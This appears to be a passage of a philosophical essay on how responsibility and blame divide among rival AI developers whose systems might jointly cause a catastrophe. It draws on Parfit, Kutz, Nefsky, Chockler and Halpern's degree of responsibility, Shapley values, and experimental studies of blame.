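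In *What 'We'?*, Lawford-Smith (2015) argues that it is a mistake to attribute obligations to uncoordinated groups. If so, rival developers have no joint duty to violate. For a group to have obligations, Dietz requires only that its members be able to make an agreement and carry it out, even if they never do. A handful of companies whose chief executives can contact one another directly seem to meet that requirement, though competition law limits what they can agree to.

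There is a similar dispute about blame. *Non-distributive blameworthiness* (2009) adapts one of Jackson's examples to argue that several people's acts can be blameworthy together when none is blameworthy by itself. A developer might welcome that conclusion, because a group with no assets or board can be blamed without anyone being penalized.

### Bad states and victims' claims

Some other philosophers define harming people as causing them to be in a bad state, such as injury or pain, regardless of how they would otherwise have fared. Barry and Øverland, in *Individual responsibility for carbon emissions*, note that such accounts may count each person who overdetermines a harm as harming the victim. This requires each person's act to be a cause of the harm by itself, and Schaffer argues in *Overdetermining Causes* that it is.

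These accounts fit injury better than death. A dead person is not obviously in any state, and a painless death seems bad by comparison with the life it takes away. *What it means for an event to harm* defends a version that compares victims with how they were before the event. On this version, A's system harms the people it kills, because they were alive until then. But the version also implies that someone who destroys a medicine on its way to a patient does not harm the patient, who is no worse off than before.

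Dietz also doubts that causing a death without hastening it is bad enough to explain our reaction to the two killers. He imagines two dying hospital patients who refuse a drug that would kill them painlessly at the exact moment their disease would have. The drug would also make their organs usable, which would save another person's life. Dietz thinks it is at least an open question whether the doctor should give it to them anyway, whereas nobody thinks a doctor may kill two healthy patients to save one. If this is right, each developer in the simultaneous case has harmed its victims but done something less serious than ordinary killing.

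A different approach starts from the claims people have against anyone who would kill them. On this view, A violates its victims' claims by what its own system does to them, and B's conduct is irrelevant. Unlike Parfit's principle, this view can explain why A does wrong even when the other threat is a natural disaster. Suppose A's system kills everyone just when an asteroid, rather than a rival's system, would have. A then belongs to no group of wrongdoers, but most of us would still say that it wronged the people it killed.

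According to Barry and Øverland, someone does harm, in the clearest cases, when a complete causal process connects their action to the injury. The victim then ordinarily has a claim that the agent cannot easily override by pointing to the burden on themselves or to the greater good. This account gives the right answer in the first-mover case, where such a process connects A's system, but not B's, to the deaths.

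It is less helpful in the threshold case. In one of Barry and Øverland's examples, 51 people shovel garden waste into a lake, and the rising water drowns a man named Robinson on his island, though fifty loads or fewer would have been enough to kill him. Barry and Øverland allow that there may or may not be a complete process from any one person's shovelling to his death. If several developers' systems gradually took over an economy, it could be just as unclear whether developer A's contribution had violated anyone's claims.

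Supporters of this view must also explain why a claim matters to people who will die at the same moment whether or not A respects it. They can answer that people have a right not to be killed, and not merely a right to the extra life this usually brings. The problem is more serious if stopping alone would make the catastrophe more likely. If claims override the greater good, A would then have to stop even though this would put everyone in more danger, including the people whose claims it was respecting. Those people might prefer to waive their claims, although nobody has asked them.

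*Overdetermination and Obligation* argues, against Parfit, that agents' intentions determine which acts are wrong in these cases. On this view, it would be easier to condemn X and Y, who both want their victim dead, than AI developers, who do not want a catastrophe.

### The act-consequentialist reply

Parfit later abandoned his own principle. In *What We Together Do* (1988), an unfinished draft, he defends act consequentialism, on which an act is right if it produces the best outcome available to the agent. He pictures better outcomes as higher ground on a map. In the simultaneous case, each developer is in a flat valley, because nothing it can do alone would improve the outcome. If stopping alone would make things worse, the developer is on a lower peak, where any step it takes alone leads down. In both situations the developers could reach higher ground by moving together. On this view,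 they act wrongly together even though each does nothing wrong, just as a group can be strong even though each member is weak.

This judgement concerns objective wrongness, which depends on all the facts. Blame depends on what the agent had reason to believe. If I have every reason to think a medicine will save you and it kills you, my act is objectively wrong but I am not to blame. The two killers can therefore be blameworthy even though neither made a difference:

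- If neither knew about the other, each expected to kill someone who would otherwise have lived, and each is to blame for that.
- If they planned it together, each made the other's shot more likely by agreeing to the plan, so the agreement was wrong.
- If there was the slightest chance that the other would hold fire, shooting was wrong given what they knew, because holding fire could not have made things worse and might have saved a life.
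- If each was certain that the other would shoot and there was no agreement, neither shot was wrong, but we can still ask why they fired and may blame them for their motives.

Only the last situation fully excuses a developer's release, and it requires the developer to be certain about its rivals. Even then, the developer may have made a difference earlier, for example by entering the race or lobbying against a rule that would have stopped everyone. The excuse is somewhat easier to use when holding back requires a sacrifice. Parfit notes that if the agent sacrifices something and achieves nothing, the outcome is slightly worse, so a company that ruined itself in vain would have made a mistake.

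Consequentialists can also judge policies by their effects. Suppose a developer's policy is to release a system whenever it believes its rivals will. On one occasion the belief may be correct and the release may change nothing. But the developer will sometimes be wrong about its rivals, and rivals who learn of the policy have less reason to hold back. Adopting the policy could therefore be wrong even if following it on that occasion was not. Consequentialists can judge blame by its effects too. *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance* treats blame as important for consequentialists but derivative. They could blame a developer whose release made no difference if blaming it would deter others, though this would not show that the release was wrong.

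The reply is consistent, but Barry and Øverland bring out a problem with it. Suppose someone could still save Robinson, but only by imposing a heavy burden on each person who shovelled waste into the lake. Most people would think this fairer than imposing the same burden on a bystander, even if no single load made a difference. Similarly, a government that could prevent a catastrophe only by closing all three developers would seem entitled to make them bear the loss. An act consequentialist can justify closing them because it saves lives, but the same reasoning would allow the government to ruin three uninvolved companies if that worked equally well.

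## Responsibility through contribution and participation

An obvious reason to make the three developers pay, rather than three uninvolved companies, is that the developers helped bring about the catastrophe. Several philosophers have built theories on this idea that try to explain how people can be responsible for an outcome, or have a reason not to contribute to it, when it would have happened without them.

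### Being able to stay out of it

Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, a paper that the journal Mind published in its final form in 2012, hold that people are responsible for an outcome if and only if they meet three conditions:

- They chose their conduct autonomously, which here means little more than being able to reason about their options and choose between them.
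- Their conduct was a cause of the outcome under the NESS test.
- They had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise.

Doing "otherwise" here means avoiding being a cause of the outcome, even if it would have happened anyway. In the example, two snipers must decide at the same moment whether to shoot, and the second will shoot regardless of what the first does. If both fire, the first sniper is responsible for the death because he could have avoided being one of the killers, even though he could not have saved the victim.

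To make this precise, they give each option an "avoidance potential", which is the number of realistic combinations of other people's actions in which the agent would not be a cause if it took that option. Someone who caused an outcome is responsible for it if a reasonable alternative had a higher avoidance potential. In the threshold case, there are four combinations: both B and C contribute, only B does, only C does, or neither does. If A contributes, it is a cause in all of them except the last, where there is no catastrophe. If A holds back, it is not a cause in any of them. Contributing scores 1 and holding back scores 4, so A is responsible if holding back was a reasonable option. If A is certain that both rivals will contribute, only one combination remains and the scores are 0 and 1, which leads to the same conclusion. In the simultaneous case, the scores are 0 and 4.

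Suppose that, in the first-mover case, B planned to release its system only if A did not. That plan guaranteed a catastrophe whatever A did, so if we apply the NESS test to plans, B is a cause even though it released nothing. Braham and van Hees notice this problem in an example with two assassins and recommend applying the test to what people actually did, which would make only A responsible here.

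Competition is a weak excuse on this account. Braham and van Hees discuss herders who share a pasture. Each herder does best by grazing as many animals as possible, whatever the others do, and together they ruin the land. Every herder who contributed to the ruin is responsible if grazing fewer animals was a reasonable option. Nobody can reasonably demand that a herder keep every cow at home if the family would then starve, but demanding a smaller herd can be reasonable. Likewise, a company that would only have earned less by holding back had a reasonable option to do so.

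The account seems to go wrong if a developer would make the catastrophe more likely by stopping alone. Avoidance potential measures whether the developer would be a cause, not how likely people are to die, so the developer could improve its score by stopping even if it might have prevented the disaster by continuing. Braham and van Hees can answer that the alternative has to be reasonable, and that what is reasonable depends on what others are doing. They allow, for instance, that lying may become acceptable if it is the only way to stop other people from doing something terrible. Stopping might likewise become unacceptable if it put everyone in more danger. But they leave the question of which options are reasonable to some other moral theory, and that question is largely what Anthropic and its critics disagree about.

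The 2009 definition also conflicts with what Braham and van Hees say about one of their own examples. Joan wants to go to a wedding with two friends. One friend is going to a concert regardless, and the other will go to the wedding only if all three go, so Joan and the second friend go to the cinema. Braham and van Hees say that Joan is not responsible for the three friends' failure to be at the wedding together, since the concertgoer would never have come. But Joan's trip to the cinema was enough to ensure that failure, and she could have avoided being a cause of it by going to the wedding alone. The definition therefore makes her responsible, as it does the first sniper.

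A developer would naturally compare itself to Joan, because its restraint would have been useless unless its rivals joined in, and they were never going to. We can reply that Joan only missed a pleasant evening with her friends, whereas the sniper killed someone, and that people should stay out of a killing even when staying out saves nobody. That seems right to me as a judgement about the cases, but it relies on a distinction between killing and failing to benefit that the definition does not contain.

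### Taking part in a shared project

Christopher Kutz argues that people can be accountable for a harm even if their own acts made no difference to it. His book *Complicity* (2000) challenges two common-sense principles, which Levine summarizes in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*: people are accountable for a harm only if they made a difference to it, and only if they could control whether it happened. The no-difference argument relies on much the same principles. In the chapter *Moral Accountability and Collective Action*, Kutz objects that individuals rarely make a difference to the gravest harms of modern life, so if people were accountable only for the effects they produce, nobody would be accountable for those harms.

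Kutz's main example is the bombing of Dresden in 1945, which involved about 8,000 airmen. The firestorm would have been much the same if any one of them had not taken part. In the chapter *Complicitous Accountability*, he still holds each of them accountable for the bombing, because each acted with a "participatory intention", meaning an intention to do one's part in something a group is doing together.

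Kutz's account fits the staff of a single developer very well. An engineer may know that colleagues would have finished the model anyway, but still intend to do a share of building and releasing it. For Kutz, this participatory intention is enough to make the engineer accountable for the release. An engineer whose code the company threw away would be accountable too, which may seem harsh. But Kutz says that this intention meets only the "threshold condition" of accountability, so he can still say that some participants deserve a much milder response than others.

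People who share a project normally want the others to do their part, as members of an orchestra do. But a developer in a race would usually be glad if its competitors gave up, and Karnofsky expected some of Anthropic's rivals to be delighted if it dropped out. Each company intends to build its own system, not to contribute to an industry-wide effort that includes the others' systems. So in the simultaneous, first-mover and threshold cases, Kutz's main principle does not make the developers accountable for what they cause together. The principle would apply if they had worked together on something narrower. If three companies jointly lobbied against a law that would have stopped all of them, for example, each would be accountable for the whole campaign.

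Kutz has a chapter on "unstructured" collective harm, where people have no common project. According to *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (Nefsky 2023), Kutz appeals there to what people's acts express. A developer that releases a system it believes may be lethal expresses a shocking indifference to other people's lives, but it does so even if the system turns out to be harmless, so this criticism does not explain why the developer should answer for the deaths. *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing* (Lawson 2013) also starts from Kutz's principle and argues that it needs expanding.

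In 2020, Wieland and van Oeveren proposed a version of participation that would include rivals. On their view, people take part in causing an outcome if they add to a quantity that causes it because enough others add to it too. Nobody needs to intend anything collective. In the threshold case, that quantity might be the amount of control people have handed over to AI systems, and A, B and C all add to it even if they are rivals.

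Nefsky objects that Wieland and van Oeveren count participation in groups that are merely imaginable. If everyone in a city walked down the same quiet street at once, the crowd would crush people, but that gives nobody a reason to avoid the street on an ordinary day. She thinks they can fix this by counting only groups that might really form. Even then, she argues, adding to a quantity seems to matter morally only because we assume it could do some good or harm.

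She has a similar complaint about Kutz. Suppose a developer asks why it should join others in holding back when its own restraint would achieve nothing. If we answer that it would be doing its part in a joint effort to prevent the catastrophe, we assume that its restraint would contribute to that effort, which is what the developer doubts. If we answer instead that holding back would express solidarity, the developer could express it just as well by publishing a supportive statement and releasing the model anyway.

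This is a good objection to using participation as a reason to stop. It is a much weaker objection to Kutz's claims about accountability, because people who took part in a killing can be answerable for it afterwards even if none of them could have prevented it by dropping out.

### Helping before the outcome is settled

Nefsky's solution is that an act can help to bring about an outcome without making a difference to it. In *Featured Philosop-her* (2016), she gives the example of people who vote for a candidate in a large election. They do not expect the result to depend on their ballot, but they think, in her view rightly, that it makes a little progress towards the candidate's victory.

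Not every contribution helps, however. Fanciullo, in *What Is the Point of Helping?*, sets out the conditions that Nefsky gave in 2017. Suppose that acting in a certain way could be part of what causes an outcome. The act could help if, at the time of acting:

- The outcome may come about.
- The outcome may fail to come about.
- It may fail to come about at least partly because too few people act in that way.

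The act here is holding back, and the outcome is that the world avoids the catastrophe. A's restraint could help as long as it is possible that enough developers will hold back to prevent the catastrophe and also possible that too few will. In the simultaneous and threshold cases, each developer therefore has a reason to hold back while its rivals' decisions are still open. In the first-mover case, A and B both have this reason until one of them releases a system that nobody can stop.

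The last condition matters because an outcome can be uncertain for reasons that have nothing to do with the act. Nefsky imagines a driver who puts money in a parking meter that is already paid up until six o'clock, and parking is free after six. The police see a time past six on the meter and issue no ticket. The extra money played a part in this but was superfluous, because there was no chance of a ticket for underpaying, although the driver might still have got one for parking over the line.

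An AI catastrophe could be settled in the same limited way. Suppose B has published the weights of a lethal model and thousands of people have downloaded them. Nobody can recall the weights, though better defences might still prevent the catastrophe. If A's restraint could not improve the outcome, it is as superfluous as the money in the meter, even though the catastrophe is still uncertain. But A would have to be sure of that, because if a second lethal system would make the defenders' job harder, A's restraint could still help them.

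It is less clear whether the outcome is settled when a developer can confidently predict what its rivals will do. B's board can vote against a release until the moment it happens, so in one sense restraint remains possible. But in discussing the quiet street, Nefsky says that people have no reason to contribute to a group effort if they know that nobody else will join in and there is no possibility of success. If "possible" means that there is a real chance that rivals will hold back, a developer that was rightly certain they would go on would have no reason to stop. A version of the no-difference argument would still apply to that developer, though few developers could honestly claim such certainty about several competitors.

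Nefsky also accepts that the reason is weaker when the outcome is nearly settled, and she describes the resulting obligation as imperfect. For example, people ought to choose often enough not to fly or drive, but no single trip need be wrong. An imperfect obligation could apply to a gradual loss of human control, in which each company makes hundreds of small decisions about what to hand over to its systems. It fits the simultaneous case poorly, because one release is enough to kill everyone and a developer's restraint on other occasions would hardly excuse that release.

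Fanciullo doubts that Nefsky has found the right reason. Nefsky's main example is a version of Parfit's cart of water for men in a desert, with 10,000 donors who each have a pint to give. Fanciullo replaces all but one of them with machines, each as likely to release its pint as a donor would have been. Machines do not act, so if the relief effort fails, the cause will not be too few acts of giving, and on Nefsky's view the one human donor has no reason to give. Fanciullo finds it hard to believe that replacing the other donors matters, since the remaining donor's pint would play the same role either way. Nefsky's view would also imply that A's reason to hold back disappears if B and C let software decide when to release their models.

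Nefsky could also count what the machines do. But Fanciullo argues that Nefsky would then have to say the same about one machine that releases either all 9,999 pints or none, where adding a pint seems pointless. Fanciullo suspects that what matters is whether other people are willing to contribute. For now this objection would not help a developer much, because people still run its rivals and can decide to hold back.

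### Making the catastrophe more secure

In *Reasons for action*, Gunnemyr and Touborg (2022) propose that you have a reason to act in a certain way if doing so makes a good outcome more secure and a bad one less secure. An outcome is more secure the more things would have to change to prevent it. This account does not depend on how likely anyone is to cooperate.

In one example, you and a colleague named Suzy both press a button to shut down a failing nuclear reactor, and either button would have been enough. Your press made no difference to whether the reactor shut down. But because you pressed, a disaster would have required both you and Suzy to act differently. If you hadn't, it would have required only Suzy to act differently. Your press made the shutdown more secure, and that gave you a reason to press.

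Another example has the same structure as the threshold case. You and two other people own boats on a lake, and its ecosystem will collapse if two or more of you use a cheap toxic paint. All three of you use it. For the lake to survive, two of you would have had to choose differently. If you had used the safe paint, only one of the others would have had to. So you had a reason to use the safe paint, even though the lake would have died anyway. Similarly, in the threshold case, two developers would have to hold back to prevent the catastrophe, and if A does, only one more has to.

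The simultaneous case works the same way. If a fourth developer, D, also releases a lethal system, its release kills nobody who would otherwise have lived, but it raises the number of developers that would have to hold back to prevent the catastrophe from three to four. Each further developer raises that number by one.

Counting, however, exaggerates the importance of developers who join late. Suppose each developer independently has a 10 percent chance of holding back. The chance that all of them hold back is 1 percent with two developers, 0.1 percent with three and 0.01 percent with four. The third developer lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by 0.9 percentage points, but the fourth lowers it by only 0.09. Gunnemyr and Touborg show that D has some reason to hold back, which is enough to reject the claim that it has none. They do not claim that equal steps in security give equally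 strong reasons, and they set aside how to measure a reason's strength.

Gunnemyr and Touborg think Nefsky's account is too generous in a different way. In one example, you and Sally are on a game show, standing on opposite sides of a wall, and you each win a million dollars if you both raise a hand or both keep your hands down. You both raise a hand and win. Nefsky's account implies that you had a reason to keep your hand down, because Sally might have kept hers down, in which case keeping yours down could have helped. On Gunnemyr and Touborg's account, you had no such reason, because Sally raised her hand and keeping yours down would have lost you both the money.

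This difference matters for Anthropic's warning about stopping alone. Suppose again that the best outcome is for A and B both to stop, the worst is for only A to stop, and B in fact goes on. If A stopped, the best outcome would be closer, because only B would then have to change, but going on would prevent the worst outcome. On Gunnemyr and Touborg's account, A therefore has a reason to stop and a reason to go on, and the account does not determine which is stronger. A developer that cited the danger of stopping alone might be right to continue, but on this account it would still have a reason to stop.

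One objection is that A does not control B's decision. If we hold B's and C's actual choices fixed in the simultaneous case, the catastrophe happens whatever A does, and A cannot make it any more or less secure. Gunnemyr and Touborg accept this reasoning but think we should not hold those choices fixed. They rely on a principle of moral harmony: if everyone involved acts as they have reason to act, they will bring about the best outcome they could have reached together. So if the lake dies when the owners could have saved it, at least one owner must have ignored a reason, and since all three are in the same position, they all did.

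They use the same principle against accounts on which someone has a reason to act only if the prospect of success is good enough. If all three owners are unwilling to use the safe paint, each has little prospect of saving the lake, so on these accounts none has a reason to try. Each owner's unwillingness then excuses the other two. Rival developers excuse one another in the same way when they all use the no-difference argument.

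An act consequentialist can reject moral harmony, as Parfit did when he came to think that a group can act wrongly even if no member does. So this argument will not persuade someone who already accepts the moral premise of the no-difference argument. It does show that accepting that premise means accepting that people can cause a disaster they could easily have avoided together, even though none of them failed to do anything they had reason to do.

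### The superfluous contributor

The accounts disagree most sharply about someone who contributes after enough others have already done so. In one version of the threshold case, A and B have given their systems so much control that people can no longer take it back. The catastrophe is now certain but has not yet happened. C then contributes too, and all three systems take part in the catastrophe.

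| Account | Simultaneous case | First-mover case | Threshold case | Superfluous contributor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braham and van Hees: who is responsible? | A, B and C | A | A, B and C | Responsible |
| Kutz: who is accountable for the whole? | All, but only if they share a project | Both, but only if they share a project | All, but only if they share a project | Accountable if it joined a shared project |
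| Nefsky: who has a reason to hold back? | A, B and C, while enough of them might | A and B, while both might | A, B and C, while enough of them might | No reason |
| Gunnemyr and Touborg: who has a reason to hold back? | A, B and C | A and B, when both are deciding whether to build | A, B and C | No reason |

The verdicts on the threshold case assume that holding back was a reasonable option. In the first-mover case, Gunnemyr and Touborg can say that B had a reason to hold back without counting B as a cause of the deaths. Touborg holds that a cause must make its effect more secure and be connected to it by a genuine process, and no such process connects B's system to the deaths.

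For Braham and van Hees, C, the superfluous contributor, is responsible because C's and A's contributions were together enough for the catastrophe, and C could have stayed out. Nefsky would say that C's restraint could no longer help. Gunnemyr and Touborg reach the same conclusion by looking at which choices remain. A and B can no longer undo what they did, so the catastrophe happens in every situation still possible, and C cannot make it more secure.

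These verdicts conflict less than they seem to. Gunnemyr and Touborg discuss only reasons that come from promoting an outcome, and they leave room for others, such as the reason to keep a promise. C might have a duty not to be one of the killers, even if fulfilling it would save nobody. Braham and van Hees need some duty of this kind, because they believe a person responsible for a bad outcome should have acted differently.

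On Gunnemyr and Touborg's account, C's excuse also requires that A's and B's contributions already be irreversible when C acts. A developer that releases its system while its rivals can still hold back is therefore not a superfluous contributor, even if it is sure that they will go ahead.

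## Dividing blame or multiplying it

A developer that accepts some responsibility for a catastrophe can still argue about how much. If three developers caused it, each might accept only a third of the blame, and a smaller share whenever another company enters the field. This assumes that blame is split among developers like a restaurant bill. The alternative is that each developer can bear all of it.

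### How far an act was from being pivotal

*Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* (Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2013) describes a real death with the structure of the simultaneous case. At the end of a five-hour siege at a barrister's house in London, the barrister aimed a gun at the police and three marksmen fired. The post-mortem found wounds to the brain, heart and liver, any one of which could have been fatal.

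In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern propose a way to calculate an act's degree of responsibility in such cases. The degree is 0 if the act did not cause the outcome and 1/(k + 1) if it did, where k is the smallest number of other changes that would have made the act pivotal. One marksman's shot would have been pivotal only if the other two had held fire, so k is 2 and the degree is 1/3. The barrister's decision to aim the gun was already pivotal, so its degree is 1. An inquest found that the police had fired lawfully, so the 1/3 is not a measure of guilt.

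Chockler and Halpern define an agent's degree of blame as the degree of responsibility it should have expected, given what it believed before acting. In a firing squad of ten, one rifle has a live bullet and nobody knows which. The person who fires the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

In the threshold case, suppose A knows that all three developers will contribute, but thinks it equally likely that the catastrophe takes one, two or three contributions. The degrees are then 1/3, 1/2 and 1, and A's blame is their average, about 0.61. In the chance case, suppose that each developer has an independent 10 percent risk and that any systems that fail do so at the same moment. A's blame is:

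0.1 × (0.81 × 1 + 0.18 × 1/2 + 0.01 × 1/3) ≈ 0.09

The terms in brackets cover the cases where neither rival's system fails, one does, or both do. The three developers' blame adds up to about 0.27, the probability of catastrophe.

These numbers depend on whose beliefs we use. Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing about a well-documented side effect. The doctor's blame is 0 if we use the doctor's own beliefs, but high if we use the beliefs a competent doctor would have had. The second standard would stop a developer from lowering its blame by skipping safety tests or convincing itself that the risk is low.

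Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave an agent's intentions and alternatives out of their measure of responsibility, and they suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for it.

### Shares that add up to one

A voter on the winning side has a degree of responsibility of 1 whether the vote was 1–0 or 100–99. But the voter in the larger election could reasonably object that 99 others voted the same way. Chockler and Halpern suggest that the Shapley value could capture this difference. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 to divide the benefits of cooperation.

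Suppose the developers join one at a time. A developer's Shapley value is the fraction of all possible orders in which its arrival makes the catastrophe happen. Three developers, A, B and C, can join in six orders. If one contribution is enough, the first to join makes the difference, and A joins first in two of the six orders, so its value is 1/3. If the catastrophe takes two contributions, the second to join makes the difference, and if it takes three, the last does. A is in each of those positions in two orders as well, so its value is still 1/3.

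| Contributions the catastrophe takes | k | Degree of responsibility | Sum for all three | Shapley value | Sum for all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Two | 1 | 1/2 | 1.5 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Three | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1/3 | 1 |

The Shapley values always add up to one because exactly one developer makes the difference in each order. Chockler and Halpern's degrees need not add up to one, because they measure separately how far each developer was from being pivotal. As *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) explains, Chockler and Halpern's degree allows comparisons between different situations, whereas a Shapley-based value compares the agents within one situation. The three developers are alike in every row of the table, so their Shapley value is always the same.

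The two measures also differ when contributions are unequal. In the earlier example of four developers, A's contribution is enough alone, B's is enough with C's or D's, and C's and D's together are not enough. Chockler and Halpern's degree is 1/2 for A and B and 1/3 for C and D. The Shapley value is 7/12 for A, 1/4 for B and 1/12 each for C and D. The Shapley value separates A from B because A had to hold back for the catastrophe to be prevented, whereas B could have gone ahead if A, C and D had all stopped. Chockler and Halpern's degree depends only on the smallest group that could have prevented it, so it is the same for A and B.

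*Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) uses the Shapley value to divide a group's blame among its members. The Shapley axioms require the members' shares to add up to the group's total. The method therefore assumes that blame is divisible, so one of three developers can't cite the result as evidence that it bears only a third of the blame.

### The pie fallacy

The philosopher Alex Kaiserman calls it the "pie fallacy" to assume that each outcome comes with a fixed amount of responsibility, so that a larger share for one person leaves less for everyone else. Michael Zimmerman made a similar criticism in 1985. On their view, how responsible you are for an outcome depends on you, the outcome and how you are connected to it, not on how responsible other people are.

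Kaiserman compares three shootings. In the first, a lone assassin kills the victim. In the second, two assassins hit the victim at the same moment, and either bullet would have been enough. Each has done everything the lone assassin did, with the same result, so each is fully responsible. In the third, the victim is unusually hardy and it takes both bullets to kill him, so Kaiserman thinks each assassin is only partly responsible. He does not commit the pie fallacy here, because an assassin would be responsible to the same degree if the other bullet had come from a gun that went off by accident.

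Zimmerman thinks even each of the hardy victim's killers is no less responsible than a lone assassin. He argues that a lone assassin's bullet also kills only if other conditions hold, such as the victim's not wearing a bulletproof vest, and that a second person's shot is one more such condition. Kaiserman replies that when we judge responsibility, we treat the missing vest as background and the second shot as a cause.

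Kaiserman holds that each developer is fully responsible in the simultaneous case and less responsible if the catastrophe takes all three. Chockler and Halpern reverse this order, giving each developer a degree of responsibility of 1/3 in the first case and 1 in the second. Kaiserman accuses them of the pie fallacy, which treats responsibility as a fixed total to be divided, but the charge is only partly fair. Their degrees can add up to three, so the total is not fixed. A's degree is 1/3 in the simultaneous case because its act was redundant, and it would be the same if the other two threats were asteroids, which are not responsible for anything.

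The charge is much stronger against anyone who uses the Shapley value to measure blame. If a fourth developer releases an equally lethal system, A's value in the simultaneous case falls from 1/3 to 1/4, though A has acted no differently and its system has killed just as many people. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility falls by the same amount. If either number measured guilt, a developer could reduce its guilt by helping a competitor build another lethal system.

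### Two ideas of causal contribution

Bernstein, in *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility*, discusses the same pair of double shootings. She starts from the intuitive principle that people are morally responsible for an outcome in proportion to their actual causal contribution to it. This principle does not settle which pair of assassins is more responsible, because there are two ways to think about contribution.

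If causing a death means producing it, each shooter contributes more in the ordinary case, where one bullet is enough to kill, than in the hardy one, where it takes both. If it means being someone on whom the death depends, the hardy victim's killers contribute more, since either could have saved him by not firing. Bernstein imagines five soldiers who must all press a button to launch a weapon at a group of children. One refuses, and that alone stops the launch because it required all five.

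Bernstein does not choose between these ideas. Her analysis suggests that Kaiserman and Chockler and Halpern disagree partly because they measure different things. Kaiserman's intuition fits production, while Chockler and Halpern's degree measures closeness to dependence. In the simultaneous case, the catastrophe depended on each developer less than it would have if all three systems had been necessary, but each developer's system still did enough to kill everyone.

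She also points out that an agent's proportion can be a matter of luck. The assassins don't know whether their victim is hardy, and developers don't know how much damage society can withstand. If Bernstein's principle is right, how responsible a developer is may depend on facts it could not have discovered.

Bernstein argues that no leading theory of causation measures contribution in the way that matters morally. In one of her cases, Joe needs $800 for rent. Two friends owe him $500 each and two owe him $300 each. None of them pays, and he loses his home. The friends with the larger debts seem more responsible, but the but-for test cannot explain why. The Shapley value can, because it is 1/3 for each of the larger debtors and 1/6 for each of the others. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility is 1/2 for all four.

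But the Shapley value does not always match intuition either. In an example from Chockler and Halpern, a porch that can hold 999 pounds collapses because one person left 900 pounds of garbage on it and someone else added 100. The collapse required both loads, so the Shapley value is 1/2 for each person, although the one who left 900 pounds seems more responsible. A dominant AI company and a very small one could have equal values for the same reason.

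### Blame and the bill

Compensation does have a fixed total. Suppose humanity survives a catastrophe that does $900 billion of damage, and three developers are each fully responsible. If each paid in full, the victims would receive three times their losses. The bill must therefore be divided, and the Shapley value offers one reasonable rule, under which each developer pays $300 billion.

The damages a developer owes can change without any change in its blame. If C goes bankrupt, either A and B pay $450 billion each or the victims go without part of their compensation. C's bankruptcy might raise A's payment by half, but it does not make A any guiltier. Courts apportion damages by their own methods, and a company that persuades a court to charge it a third of the loss has established only what it must pay.

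Total blame has no upper limit. If the directors of all three companies each felt as guilty as they would have if their own company had acted alone, their combined guilt would not be excessive.

### The developer that came second

In the first-mover case, suppose that B was just as reckless as A and its system was just as lethal, but A's system killed everyone first. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility is 0 for B. For A it is 1 if we may imagine B's system running without harming anybody, and 1/2 if we may not.

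The Shapley value depends on how we describe the outcome. If the outcome is a catastrophe at any time that year, either system was enough to cause it, so each developer's value is 1/2. If the outcome is the catastrophe in March, A's value is 1 and B's is 0. We therefore can't use the calculation to decide whether B shares responsibility for the deaths, because we have to decide that before choosing which outcome to use.

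Even if B caused no deaths, it may be as blameworthy as A. The difference between them is moral luck, meaning luck that affects how we morally judge someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* gives the example of a would-be murderer whose bullet misses because the victim trips. We seem to blame this person less than a successful murderer, yet neither could control whether the victim tripped. Blaming them differently conflicts with the principle that we should judge people only for what they control.

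Hartman's *In Defense of Moral Luck* accepts that luck in results can partly determine how blameworthy someone is. Zimmerman instead separates what people are responsible for from how much they are to blame. On his view, a successful murderer is responsible for a death and a failed one is not, but they can be equally blameworthy. Likewise, A would be responsible for billions of deaths and B for none, but they would be equally to blame.

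This suggests blaming both developers for the risk they took. Critics could then judge them without finding out whose system struck first, and could do so before any catastrophe happened. They could also blame a developer whose gamble turned out well.

The difficulty is deciding which risk to count. Suppose A and B know that both systems are lethal, and that A's has a 90 percent chance of striking first. If the first to strike has a degree of responsibility of 1, Chockler and Halpern's measure of blame is 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. B would then deserve less blame merely for being slower, and none if A were certain to destroy the world first. This would bring back the no-difference argument in another form. To avoid it, we have to judge B by how dangerous its system would have been if A's had not existed, and by that standard A and B are equally reckless.

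Some people will still feel that a company that killed everyone deserves harsher blame than one that only might have. Zimmerman's distinction explains part of this feeling, since only A would owe anyone an apology or compensation for the deaths. On Hartman's view, A could also be more blameworthy. A developer deciding whether to go ahead can't rely on this difference, because it doesn't yet know whether its system will be the one that kills people.

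### How observers assign blame

Psychologists have tested some of these ideas with games. Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2010), in *Spreading the blame*, asked 69 participants to play ten rounds in a team with three computer players. Each player had 12 seconds to count the triangles in a complicated diagram. After each round, participants rated every player's responsibility for the team's win or loss from 0 to 10. The experimenters varied the rule for winning:

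- The players' errors had to add up to no more than six.
- No player could be wrong by more than two.
- At least one player had to get the exact answer.

Suppose that, under the rule about errors of more than two, John is wrong by four and Toby by three. Neither could have saved the round alone, so the but-for test gives both a rating of 0. Chockler and Halpern's measure gives each half the maximum, or 5. Across the experiment, their measure had a median correlation of 0.61 with participants' ratings, compared with 0.46 for the but-for test and 0.42 for a model based only on the size of each player's error. Their measure was the best fit for 52 of the 69 participants, and the error model was the best fit for the other 17.

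*Finding fault* (Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2012) found that participants blamed a failed player more when a successful teammate's contribution was also necessary than when that teammate could have done the player's job. The same number of players had failed in both situations, so participants were not simply dividing blame by the number of players who failed.

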